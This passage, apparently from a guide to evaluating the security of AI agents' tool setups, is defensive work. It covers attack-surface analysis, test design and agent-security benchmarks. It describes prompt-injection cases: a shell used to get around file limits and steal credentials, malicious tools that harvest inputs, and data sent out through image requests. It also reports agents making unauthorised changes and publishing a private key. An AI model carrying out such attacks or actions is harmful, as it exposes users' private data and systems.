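A shared vocabulary helps when several parties have to compare such lists. NIST, the US standards agency, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* in August 2025, after a workshop with about 140 experts. It offers two ways to classify tools. One sorts them by function into perception, reasoning and action, the categories Stein's count also used. Action has seven types: logging in, operating a computer, running code, extending other software, controlling physical devices, contacting people and contacting other agents.

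This works well as a checklist for missing entries, but it can make a risky tool look harmless. Memory, for example, comes under reasoning, yet a memory tool can store a stranger's instruction in one session and return it in a later one.

NIST's other classification combines what a tool may do with where it does it:

| | Read only | Constrained write | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted environment | Answering from retrieved documents | Using one application through its interface | Coding agent in a trusted repository |
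| Untrusted environment | Web research | Browser use | Computer use |

C belongs in the bottom row, and its column depends on which connectors are on. B is harder to place. The bottom row is the safer choice because any customer can write to the model, but B's refund tool is a constrained write and its tools reach only the operator's own systems, which suggests the top row. The workshop also raised criteria that neither classification includes, such as whether an action is reversible, how well people can observe its effects, and how much discretion the agent has in using the tool.

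### Shells and browsers

A *shell*, or command line, does not fit in one row of the inventory because its entry under both "reads" and "changes" would be "whatever this account can reach". A browser doesn't fit either, since each site is in effect another tool. For both, the evaluator has to list the files the account can open, the network addresses the machine can contact, the passwords stored on it and the sites already logged in. A browser that starts with an empty profile and one that shares the employee's logins need separate entries.

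A shell can also let a model bypass the limits on other tools. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a demonstration by PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's coding application. A web page contained hidden instructions for the model to collect credentials. The application's file tools blocked access to the file that held them, so the model read it with a shell command. The browser tool could open only approved sites, but one of those sites let anyone create an address and log whatever was sent to it. Both restrictions would have looked sound in an inventory that covered each tool separately.

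When a deployment includes a shell, the evaluator has to recheck every other limit with the shell in mind. Only the limits that the operating system or the network enforces still count, because they apply whichever tool the model picks.

### Checking a supplier's labels

MCP lets suppliers fill in part of the inventory. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers describe four optional hints in a post on tool annotations: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with outside parties. If a supplier gives no hints, the specification defaults to the most cautious setting for all four. B's refund tool should keep the cautious setting for repeated calls, because a second identical call may pay a second refund.

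Many suppliers leave the hints out. Afsar found none on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Suppliers were all-or-nothing, with 72 servers providing hints for every tool and 122 providing none. In an earlier hand-picked sample, which included well-known reference servers, only 41.5% of tools lacked hints. An evaluator who knows mainly the popular servers will therefore expect more hints than C's connectors are likely to have.

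Even a complete set of hints has limited use, since a dishonest supplier can mark a tool that deletes files as "read only". None of the hints covers whose credentials the tool uses or whether the data is private.

Descriptions can be wrong without any dishonesty. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared what suppliers wrote with what their code does. Let Φ be a tool's functions and Ψ its effects on its surroundings, each either as claimed in the description or as actual in the code. A tool is inconsistent if

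Φ(claimed) ≠ Φ(actual), or Ψ(actual) ⊄ Ψ(claimed).

A tool's function has to match its description exactly, whereas its effects only have to stay within what the supplier declared. In one illustration, a weather tool returns the forecast as described, but it also saves the city to the user's history and sends the query to an analytics service, two effects the description doesn't cover.

They applied this test to 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and found 9.93% inconsistent. The most common fault was overclaiming, where a tool does less than its supplier promised, so 9.93% is not the share of tools with a hidden danger. The figure also depends on a language model's judgements, although the method asks the model both whether a description fits and whether it doesn't, and settles conflicts in a further step. A small fraction of servers accounted for most of the cases, so one bad description is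 a reason for an evaluator to check everything else from the same supplier.

If a tool's code is available, software can identify the tool's effects from it. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes *static analysis*, which examines a program without running it and finds every point where it could touch a file or the network. This method tends to overstate what a tool can do. It can establish that a tool writes files, but often not which ones, because the model supplies the path during the call. A supplier that runs a connector on its own machines may not share the code, in which case the evaluator should mark the row as unverified and keep the pessimistic defaults.

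The list of inputs can be incomplete too. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues built tools whose servers accepted undocumented inputs, such as a "delete" option on a file tool. Sixteen models supplied a risky undocumented input in only 0.78% of 768 tests. But these tests had no attacker, who could name the hidden option in text the model reads. For an important tool, the evaluator should ask the supplier what the server accepts, or send it a few unlisted inputs in a test account.

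### From possible losses to labels

An inventory records what tools do, but not which outcomes would be bad. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts with the people who could lose something. It adapts *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which safety engineers use in aviation and for autonomous vehicles to look for hazards in how parts interact, even when each part works correctly.

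Their example is an assistant that resolves calendar conflicts with three tools, which list events, change events and send email. A user enters a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and, in its message to the colleague, reveals the reason. Nobody attacked it and no tool malfunctioned. The analysis finds this hazard in five steps:

1. List everyone whom the system affects. Here these are the user and the other people at the meeting.
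2. Write down what each of them values and turn it into a loss. The user values privacy, so the loss is disclosure. The colleagues value prompt notice, so the loss is delay.
3. Look for behaviour that could cause each loss, such as putting private details in a notification.
4. Decide which losses matter enough to prevent, and write a requirement for each. Notifications may contain only essential details unless the user allows more.
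5. Turn the requirement into a rule that software can check at each tool call. No email may contain information that its recipient is not entitled to see.

The same steps work for B. Customers value confidentiality, so one loss is that a customer's record is shown to another customer. This could happen if the model looks up a customer number that someone typed in the chat. The record tool must therefore open only the record of the customer being served. A review of the tool's code alone could miss this problem, because the tool works as its developers intended.

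Applying such rules requires knowing which data is private and which tools send data out, so Doshi and colleagues would require three labels on every MCP tool: its *capability*, such as reading, writing or executing; the *confidentiality* of its data; and the level of *trust* in its outputs, meaning whether anyone has verified them. Software outside the model then intercepts each call. It can block a flow from private data to a tool that writes externally, require a step such as notifying everyone after a change, let a harmless step through, or ask the user.

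The evidence for this design is still limited. Doshi and colleagues modelled it in Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length for a violation. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings and notify people. They have not yet tried the rules on a working agent, where the hard part is tracking information through the model. Once an appointment and a meeting time are in the same context, either could influence anything the model writes next. Treating every later message as private would block most useful mail, while guessing which text influenced which message would let some leaks through.

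Someone also has to supply the labels. Doshi and colleagues trust a company's labels on its own tools and suggest certification or approved vendors for the rest. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers listed five open proposals for new annotations, including a draft by GitHub and OpenAI for trust and sensitivity labels. Until something like it is widely used, C's evaluator has to assign the labels by hand.

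### Listing capabilities instead of tools

An organisation with hundreds of agents may find it impractical to give each tool its own row. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which lists what an agent can do, regardless of which tools it uses. They argue that many tools, such as the various web search services, do the same thing, while a single GitHub server does many different things. Controls for particular tools would also soon be out of date.

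The framework covers 13 agent capabilities in three groups. The cognitive capabilities are planning, delegating to other agents and choosing tools. The interaction capabilities include internet access, business transactions and official communication, and the operational capabilities cover running code, managing files and data, and managing systems. A development team declares its agent's capabilities and looks up the matching risks in a register. The team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and must apply the listed controls to any risk that scores above the organisation's threshold.

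Khoo and colleagues use two invented agents as examples. A web research agent has three capabilities and 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass the threshold and call for 17 controls. An agent that builds and deploys simple web applications has seven capabilities and 48 applicable risks, of which 25 pass. Part of the difference in how many risks pass comes from the stricter threshold chosen for the second agent, so the counts don't measure how much riskier it is.

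This method would save a lot of work for C. Its eighty connector tools might reduce to six or seven capabilities, and another search connector would add none. But the method leaves out detail. B has the same capabilities whether its record tool opens one customer's record or everyone's. The difference appears only under access controls, which the framework covers separately as part of system design. Khoo and colleagues also mention risks from several capabilities interacting, as a kind of *residual risk* to consider after applying the controls, but they give no procedure for finding them. The framework therefore suits a first screening of many agents, but any agent with access to private data or money still needs the row-by-row inventory.

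### Private data, strangers' text and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant an instruction in the content that tells the model to fetch the private data and send it to them. This attack fails if any of the three is missing.

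One server can supply all three. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public comments that anyone can write, read private code and publish changes. More often, the three come from different suppliers. The Model Context Protocol maintainers point out that the risk of a tool that searches mail depends on what else is in the session.

C has all three elements before anyone turns on a connector. B has them too, though less obviously. The customer is the stranger, the record tool reads private data, and the chat reply is the outward channel. A customer who persuades the model to open someone else's record can read its contents in the reply. If the record tool can open only the record of the customer being served, an attacker can get only their own data.

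Outward channels are the easiest element to overlook. Willison counts any web request as one, including a request that loads an image, and even a link that the user might click. An image in a message can send data out because its address can contain the data, though employees might never think of it that way.

The rule covers theft and nothing else. An instruction to delete a folder or pay a refund needs no outward channel and may need no private data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It allows an agent at most two of the following properties within a session:

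- The agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or some other reliable check has to be in place. In Meta's example, a travel assistant reads the web and knows the user's private details, so a person confirms each booking. A research assistant that can send requests to any website works in an isolated browser without the user's data. An agent may also switch properties during a session. It can browse the web first and read internal data later, if it loses its ability to communicate externally before it reads the internal data.

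Meta's rule still doesn't account for the size of the harm. B with the safer record tool reads strangers' messages, uses a payment system and pays out money. If the payment system counts as sensitive, B has all three properties, so under the rule someone should approve every refund. An operator could reasonably decide that checking refunds capped at 50 euros is not worth an employee's time. The rule would be the same for a limit of 50,000 euros, where approval would clearly be worthwhile.

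The rule may also rely too much on human approval. Willison describes a study Anthropic published in summer 2026, in which 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent and each received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic's automatic mode, in which software makes these decisions for the user, would have blocked 89%. Meta warns that people may confirm blindly, and this result suggests that most do. For C, having a person approve every outgoing email is better than no check, but it would be a mistake to treat the channel as closed.

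Attacks on newer models also rarely succeed, as in the browser tests of Opus 5. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding application. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that the mode could stop a software package that looks legitimate but steals data when the agent runs it. Both rules are for finding where a successful attack would do damage, not for estimating how often attacks succeed, so they remain useful for C even if its model is very hard to fool.

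Neither rule covers accidents, such as one Adam and colleagues observed with Claude Haiku 4.5. A user asked the agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an older one, and then publish the project on GitHub. The file contained a private key, which the agent published with the project. The agent had read no hostile text and had carried out both requests as given. A file tool and a publishing tool were enough to leak the key, so an evaluator should also look closely at deployments that have only private data and an outward channel.

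### Computing what a set of tools allows

Willison's rule has the form "if several conditions all hold, something further becomes possible." *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) builds a general method from such rules. Let *S* and *T* be subsets of a set of capabilities *V*. A rule (*S*, *T*) means that a deployment with every capability in *S* also gets those in *T*. The rule does not apply if any capability in *S* is missing.

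The *closure* of a starting set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything the deployment can get by applying the rules repeatedly. To compute it, set *C*₀ = *A* and then

*C*ᵢ₊₁ = *C*ᵢ ∪ {every *T* whose rule has *S* ⊆ *C*ᵢ}

until nothing new appears, which takes at most as many rounds as there are capabilities. A computer can do this faster by keeping a counter for each rule with the number of conditions still missing. Each new capability lowers the counters of the rules that need it, and a rule fires when its counter reaches zero. With *n* capabilities, *m* rules and at most *k* conditions per rule, the work grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*, so even thousands of rules are no problem.

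Some capabilities are *forbidden*, such as sending client data to a stranger. A set is safe if its closure contains none of them. Spera's main theorem is that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. Three capabilities are enough to prove it. Let *f* be forbidden, and let the only rule be ({*u*₁, *u*₂}, {*f*}). Then cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁} and cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, so both sets are safe. But cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, which is unsafe. This can't happen if every rule has a single condition, because anything reachable from the union is already reachable from one of its parts.

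The result is simple, and Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known about the phenomenon. In practice, ten suppliers can each show that their connector is safe alone without showing anything about C. Testing connectors in pairs would not be enough either if three of them each supplied a different one of Willison's elements.

The closure is also *monotone*, meaning that if *A* ⊆ *B*, then cl(*A*) ⊆ cl(*B*). Under fixed rules, removing a tool therefore can never make a safe set unsafe. C's ten connectors can be on or off in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If the closure with all ten on contains nothing forbidden, that single computation shows that all 1,024 combinations are safe under the rules.

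If it contains something forbidden, the evaluator looks for the *minimal unsafe sets*, which are unsafe sets that become safe when any one member is removed. A configuration is unsafe exactly when it contains at least one of these sets, so a short list of forbidden combinations can replace a table of 1,024 verdicts. The method represents safeguards as changes to the rules. For example, a working approval step removes the rule that sending mail provides an unrestricted outward channel.

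Spera also found at least one joint condition in 42.6% of 900 recorded tool sequences from two public benchmarks (47.4% in one and 36.5% in the other). A replication on two more data sets is pending. These conditions are ordinary task dependencies, such as needing both flight and hotel results before comparing the price of a trip. Single-condition rules would therefore describe many agents badly, but the 42.6% figure doesn't measure how many tool combinations are dangerous. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ and lists a provisional patent on the method, so Spera has a commercial interest in its importance.

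### The closure of B and C by hand

B starts with strangers' messages, access to every customer's record, replies and refunds. Two rules are enough for a first analysis:

- Strangers' messages, every customer's record and replies together allow one customer to see another's data.
- Strangers' messages and refunds together allow an undeserved refund.

Both rules fire in the first round, and the second round adds nothing. If the operator limits the record tool to the customer being served, the starting set no longer includes every record, and only the refund rule fires. Whether B is then safe depends on what the operator forbids. An operator who can accept occasionally losing 50 euros may leave a single undeserved refund off the forbidden list, but should include repeated refunds for one order, since the 50-euro cap doesn't prevent them.

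For C, leave all the connectors off and assume that only staff write the firm's files. The rules could be these:

| If C has | it also gets |
|---|---|
| Mail reading | Private data and strangers' text |
| File reading | Private data |
| Browsing | Strangers' text and an outward channel |
| Mail sending | An outward channel |
| Mail reading and browsing | Entry to outside accounts that reset passwords by mail |
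| Private data, strangers' text and an outward channel | **Forbidden:** theft of the data |
| Strangers' text and entry to outside accounts | **Forbidden:** unauthorised changes to those accounts |

Deployment C starts with the ability to read mail, read files, browse and send mail. The first round adds access to private data, text written by strangers, a way to send information out, and access to outside accounts. The second round adds both forbidden outcomes, and the third adds nothing. Access to outside accounts is an example of a reachable capability, since it was never on the list of tools.

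Each of the four tools is safe alone. The minimal unsafe sets are three pairs: mail reading with mail sending, mail reading with browsing, and file reading with browsing. Any three of the four tools include at least one of these pairs, so the firm can't make C safe by removing a single tool. It would have to remove two and keep a pair that isn't on this list. Under these rules, for example, it could safely keep file reading and mail sending.

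The firm will probably prefer to keep the tools and change the rules. Suppose a person reliably checks every outgoing email, and the browser can open only a few sites whose content the firm controls. Browsing then brings in no strangers' text, and neither browsing nor mail provides an outward channel. C still has private data and strangers' text from the mailbox, but its closure contains nothing forbidden. If an employee then turns on a connector that saves notes to a workspace outside the firm, C gains an outward channel and is unsafe again. If a connector offers a shell with internet access, the shell is a minimal unsafe set by itself, because it can read files, download strangers' text and send data out.

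All of this depends on an accurate inventory. If clients upload documents to the firm's folders, file reading also brings in text written by outsiders. File reading and mail sending, which looked safe together, then become a fourth minimal unsafe set.

It depends even more on someone having written down the right rules. Willison describes a fault in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an office assistant much like C, which could send mail to the user's own inbox without approval. The messages could contain images from outside websites, and opening a message sent a request that could carry links to the user's files. An analyst might have left this kind of mail out of the rules for outward channels because it seems harmless, and the closure would then have come out as safe. A clean result should therefore be filed with the rules behind it, so that other people can look for missing rules and add one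 whenever a test or an incident reveals a gap.

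## Choosing which configurations to test and how many runs to make

A closure shows what a set of tools makes possible under a set of written rules, but measuring how often the model actually does any of it requires test runs. C's ten optional connectors can be on or off in 1,024 combinations. Testing all of these thoroughly would take more than 300,000 runs, so the accounting firm has to choose a few. It could test the largest toolset, the toolsets its staff use most, or a small selection in which every pair or triple of connectors appears together at least once.

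### Testing only the largest toolset

Turning on all ten connectors and testing that single configuration requires the least testing. The argument for it is that the model can't do anything with a smaller toolset that it couldn't do with the full one. This is correct about what is possible, because under fixed rules removing a tool never adds anything to the closure.

The argument fails for what the model tends to do. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran attacks on ten models with real tools in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*. In one attack, a malicious tool requests an input it doesn't need, such as the name of the model the agent runs on, and the attack succeeds if the model supplies it. This worked 76.5% of the time on average when the agent had no legitimate version of the tool. When the agent had both versions, the rate was 42.5%, even though the malicious tool's description now also included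 text promoting the tool. The rate fell for nine of the ten models, and for GPT-4o-mini it fell from 95% to 5%. Presumably the models often chose the legitimate tool instead. If C has a legitimate connector and a malicious one for the same job, a test with everything on could therefore show a much lower attack success rate than an employee would face after turning the legitimate one off.

A large toolset can also make the agent perform worse. Microsoft's 2025 study *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* uses the term *tool-space interference* for cases where reasonable tools make the whole system less effective when present together. The agent may take more steps, cost more, recover badly from errors or fail at the task. In Microsoft's example, an agent can work with the code-hosting site GitHub through a browser, a command line or an MCP server. If it switches to another version of the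 code in the browser, the command line stays on the old one, and the agent can lose track of which version it is editing.

Microsoft's researchers also inspected 1,470 MCP servers and found several ordinary causes of interference:

- 775 tools shared a name with a tool on another server. The most common name was "search", on 32 servers. Some harnesses refuse to start with duplicate names, while others add a prefix to tell the tools apart.
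- One tool returned an average of 557,766 *tokens*, the word fragments in which models process text. That is more than GPT-5 could take in at all.
- Of 5,983 tool results that reported no error, a language model judged that 3,536 contained one.

OpenAI advised developers at the time to offer a model fewer than 20 tools at once, and Microsoft cites a finding that large toolsets reduced some models' performance by up to 85%. Newer models probably handle large toolsets better, but C could have around eighty connector tools. An agent that struggles to choose among them may fail to carry out an attacker's instructions as well as the user's. It may also pick the wrong tool and cause harm that a smaller toolset would have avoided, and nobody can tell in advance which effect will be larger.

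The firm should still test the full toolset, because some employee will eventually turn everything on. But even if the model rarely fails in that configuration, it may fail more often in some of the other 1,023.

### Testing the toolsets people use

An operator that logs which connectors are on can test the toolsets used for most of the work. This gives the best estimate of the risk on an average working day, since a fault in a toolset that staff use 5,000 times a month does more damage than the same fault in one they use twice.

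The drawback is that this covers few of the possible combinations. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* points out that an evaluator can calculate the proportion of possible combinations that a set of tests covers. Suppose the three most popular toolsets at the firm are connectors 1 and 2, connectors 1, 2 and 3, and connector 4 alone. Testing these would cover 3 of the 45 possible pairs of connectors and 1 of the 120 possible triples. That might be enough if users' habits never changed, but a user can create a new toolset with one click, and a new deployment has no logs to show which toolsets are popular.

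### Covering every pair or triple

A *covering array* is a table for choosing a small number of varied configurations. Each row is a configuration and each column a connector, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The array has *strength t* if, for any *t* columns, all 2ᵗ patterns of on and off appear in the rows. An array of strength 2 therefore includes, for every pair of connectors, configurations with both on, both off, only the first on, and only the second on.

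Covering every on/off pattern for small groups of connectors takes surprisingly few configurations, because each configuration tests many combinations at once. Ten connectors form 45 pairs with four patterns each, or 180 patterns, and a single configuration covers 45 of them. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) lists the smallest number of configurations needed. For ten connectors, six configurations cover every pair, 12 cover every triple and 24 cover every group of four.

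They also give a way to construct the six configurations. One has every connector off, and each connector is on in a different three of the other five. There are ten ways to choose three out of five, one for each of the ten connectors. Any two connectors are on together in at least one configuration, because three plus three is more than five. Each is also on without the other in at least one configuration, because no two connectors have the same set of three.

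The table lists the connectors that are on in each configuration, for one array of each size.

| Configuration | Six that cover every pair | Twelve that cover every triple |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 10 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| 5 | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |
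| 7 | | 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| 8 | | 1, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| 9 | | 1, 2, 6, 8, 9 |
| 10 | | 1, 2, 3, 7, 9, 10 |
| 11 | | 2, 3, 4, 8, 10 |
| 12 | | 1, 3, 4, 5, 9 |

Testing every pair of connectors can miss a danger that requires three. Suppose connector 1 adds suppliers to the firm's accounts, connector 6 approves invoices and connector 7 pays approved invoices. A stranger emails a forged invoice with instructions for the model. With all three connectors on, the model can add the false supplier, approve the invoice and pay it. With only two, a person has to do the missing step and may notice the fraud. The six configurations include each pair of these connectors but never all three, so the model could pass every test. The same is true of 30 of the 120 possible triples. In the set of twelve configurations, configuration 4 has connectors 1, 6 and 7 on together.

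An evaluator who has already thought of this fraud can write it down as a rule and test that triple directly, so covering arrays are for finding problems in combinations that nobody anticipated.

NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* works through the same case for a word processor with ten text styles, such as bold and italic, and covers every triple with 13 tests. It is normal for an array to exceed the minimum size, as this one does by one test. NIST describes the sizes in its tables of covering arrays as upper bounds, and Grömping, in *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*, notes that the arrays in NIST's library are sometimes substantially larger than the best known ones. A larger array provides the same coverage but requires more runs.

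The evidence that testing small combinations of settings is enough comes from ordinary software. In one NASA application, NIST found that a single setting triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two settings accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three accounted for 98%. No failure in the systems NIST studied needed more than six. *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (2016) reports that test sets covering at least every pair of settings found over 92% of 135 known faults. Testing only two configurations, one with as much as possible turned on and one with as much as possible turned off, found about 80%. *Test them all, is it worth it?* (2017), a study of the web development tool JHipster, reports that this two-configuration method found fewer than one fault on average, while covering every pair took 41 configurations and found the five most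 important faults.

These results may not hold for AI agents. A faulty program usually fails every time it runs with the combination that triggers the fault, so one test is enough to expose it. A model given the same tools and request each time may fail only once in a hundred runs. The array therefore determines only which configurations to test, and each one needs many runs.

If connector 4 works only when connector 2 is on, some rows of the array are impossible. Deleting them would lose other combinations that only those rows contain, so NIST recommends giving the restriction to the program that generates the array. Connectors may also have more than two settings, such as off, read-only and full access. The number of tests needed to cover every combination of *t* connectors grows roughly in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *k*, for *k* connectors with *v* settings each. Going from two settings to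 three therefore more than triples the number of tests needed for three-connector combinations. Model versions add another dimension to test. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a coverage score that includes the share of intended models tested. The score is the geometric mean of five separate scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

### How many runs each configuration needs

Suppose a configuration fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

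*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a configuration completes 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. A configuration with a true failure rate of 1% would still complete 300 runs without a failure about one time in twenty.

Judging twelve configurations together requires a stricter standard. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so if the twelve bounds are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 46%. The usual correction divides the 5% by twelve, which raises the bound for 300 clean runs to about 1.8% for each configuration.

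| Clean runs per configuration | Upper bound for one configuration | Upper bound for each of twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 84% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 16.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.18% |

At 300 runs each, the twelve configurations take 3,600 runs. Adding the full toolset, which is not among the twelve, brings the total to 3,900. Testing all 1,024 toolsets would take 307,200. If the firm wants the 1% bound to hold for all twelve configurations at once, it needs 546 runs of each, or 6,552 in total.

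Pooling the results bounds only the average failure rate across the twelve configurations. No failures in 3,600 runs gives an upper bound of 0.08% on that average, but the average would also be 0.08% if one configuration had a failure rate of 1% and the other eleven had a rate of zero. The invoice fraud requires all three connectors, which are on only in configuration 4, so it could have occurred in only 300 of the 3,600 runs.

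One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on a configuration's failure rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%. If the evaluator fixes the cause, the old runs belong to a different configuration and the count starts again.

The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Three hundred repeats of one attack text say little about other attacks, and with the model's randomness turned down they may be nearly identical. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 attack texts with ten runs each. If *ρ* is the correlation between runs with the same text, the 300 runs are worth about

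300 / (1 + 9*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* = 0.5 that is 55 runs, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5%. When no run fails, the data contain no information about *ρ*, so the evaluator has to assume a value or use many different texts. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which presents a test of office agents called SABench, deals with a similar problem. Its 201 tasks come from 47 templates, and its margins of error treat the template as the independent unit.

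The bound applies only to the mix of tasks and attacks in the test, however many runs are made. If every attack text arrives by email, 300 clean runs provide no evidence about a poisoned tool description.

### Attackers who try again

If a model fails on 1% of attempts, an attacker who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts are independent.

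Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower. An *adaptive* attacker learns from each failure and changes the next attempt, so later attempts may be much more likely to succeed than the first. But some situations are almost immune, and repeating an attack there achieves little. In Superalign's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 as a computer-use agent, attack success rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed in every case, about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%.

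The formula can give results that are too high or too low, so it is better to test whole campaigns. A campaign might be one attacker making up to 100 attempts against one task, free to adapt, and it counts as one failure by the model if any attempt succeeds. If none of 300 separate campaigns succeeds, the 1% bound applies to campaigns of that kind. This can take 30,000 attempts for one configuration, so the firm would have to reserve it for the toolsets where a successful attack would do the most harm.

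### Live servers, sandboxed copies and simulated tools

The evaluator also has to decide what the tools connect to. Live servers are the most realistic choice because they produce the errors, delays and overlong outputs that agents meet in practice. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used real MCP servers for tasks such as financial analysis and web search. But live servers' data and code change, so a second run may not be comparable with the first. Many also require a login, which prevented Microsoft from testing some of the most popular ones automatically. Above all, a successful attack on a live server does real damage. For example, a test of C with an employee's actual mailbox could send a client's tax return to a stranger.

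A sandboxed copy runs the real software where it can't hurt anyone. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a real command line, browser and file system, along with private copies of a file-sharing service, a code repository and an issue tracker. The main limitation for C is that nobody can copy a connector that runs only on its supplier's machines. The best substitute is a test account on the live service, filled with invented clients. A copy also goes out of date, and invented data is usually tidier than the contents of a real mailbox.

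Simulated tools are programs that imitate the real ones, and they are cheap and start from exactly the same state every time. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated service for food delivery, shopping and travel booking. SABench simulates email, calendars and support tickets, and scores a run by replaying every change the agent made. However, whoever writes the simulation usually works from the tool's description. If the real tool also sends data to an analytics service that the description doesn't mention, the simulation will leave that out too.

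Some tests also simulate the user, with a second language model writing the user's replies. Zheng and colleagues checked whether the choice of model mattered by replacing GPT-4.1 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the simulated customer in all the delivery tasks. The ranking of the agents changed only slightly.

In realistic environments, some runs end before the agent reaches anything dangerous. This happened in 35% to 49% of the tasks in OpenAgentSafety, often because the agent couldn't log in or find its way around a website. If 40% of C's runs end this way, 300 runs contain only 180 real tests, and the bound for a clean result rises from 1.0% to 1.7%.

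For C, it makes sense to do most of the 3,600 runs with simulated tools and repeat a few hundred with the real connectors in test accounts. If the results differ much, the simulation needs work before anyone relies on it. Hard limits, such as a block on mail to outside addresses, need to be tested on the real software, because simulated runs can't show whether it enforces them.

### What the existing benchmarks test

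Published benchmarks can provide attacks and scoring methods, although none of them tested C's connectors.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSB (Zhang and colleagues) | Malicious tools and poisoned data, on real MCP tools | 2,000 attack cases of 12 types, ten models | Attacks succeeded 40.35% of the time on average |
| MCP-SafetyBench (Zong and colleagues) | Attacks through servers, the host application and users | 245 cases, 20 attack types, 13 models | 29.8% to 48.2%, depending on the model |
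| OpenAgentSafety (Vijayvargiya and colleagues) | Harmful requests, manipulative colleagues and ordinary tasks with hidden risks | 356 tasks, seven models | Unsafe behaviour in 49% to 73% of the tasks that reached the risky point |
| Risky-Bench (Zheng and colleagues) | Attacks through users, surroundings, memory, tool feedback and the agent's own instructions | 750 tasks, seven models | 25% to 60%, depending on the model |
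| SABench (*Task Success Is Not Enough*) | Unauthorised changes during harmless office requests | 201 tasks, 11 models | Unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs |

*MCPTox*, a 2025 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, is narrower. According to Zhang and colleagues, it covers only instructions hidden in tool descriptions, and a language model wrote its test cases. Zong and colleagues count 11 attack types in it and note that it uses real servers but has no multi-step tasks. It would work for a quick check of C's connector descriptions, but it would miss attacks through the mailbox.

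The percentages in the table are not comparable, because the benchmarks count different things as success. In one MCP-SafetyBench case, the user asks about shares in Johnson & Johnson, and a tampered tool silently looks up Tesla instead. The attack counts as successful although the model planned the task correctly. Attacks inside the host application succeeded 81.9% of the time on average, and one that forges identity information worked every time on all 13 models. These attacks assume that the attacker already controls part of the harness, so their success rates measure the harness at least as much as the model. Risky-Bench has a similar category, in which the attacker rewrites the agent's system instructions. For C, attacks through mail, connector outputs and connector descriptions are more relevant than either of these categories.

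MSB's results show how a weak model can look safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest attack success rate, 19.7%, but completed only 34% of its tasks under attack. GPT-5 had an attack success rate of 37.2% and completed 84% of its tasks. Zhang and colleagues multiply the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks resisted, which gives 27% for Llama and 53% for GPT-5. This score helps identify incompetent models, but a high completion rate can offset successful attacks. An accounting firm would not accept stolen data in exchange for more completed tasks, so it should look at the two rates separately.

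OpenAgentSafety has the best scoring method to follow. A program checks the final state of the files and websites for actual harm, while a language model reads the whole run and also counts unsafe attempts that failed. For GPT-4o, the program found harm in 33% of the runs that reached the risky point, and the language model judged 66% unsafe. Both checks are needed, because in 6% to 15% of tasks the language model rated a run safe even though the program had found damage.

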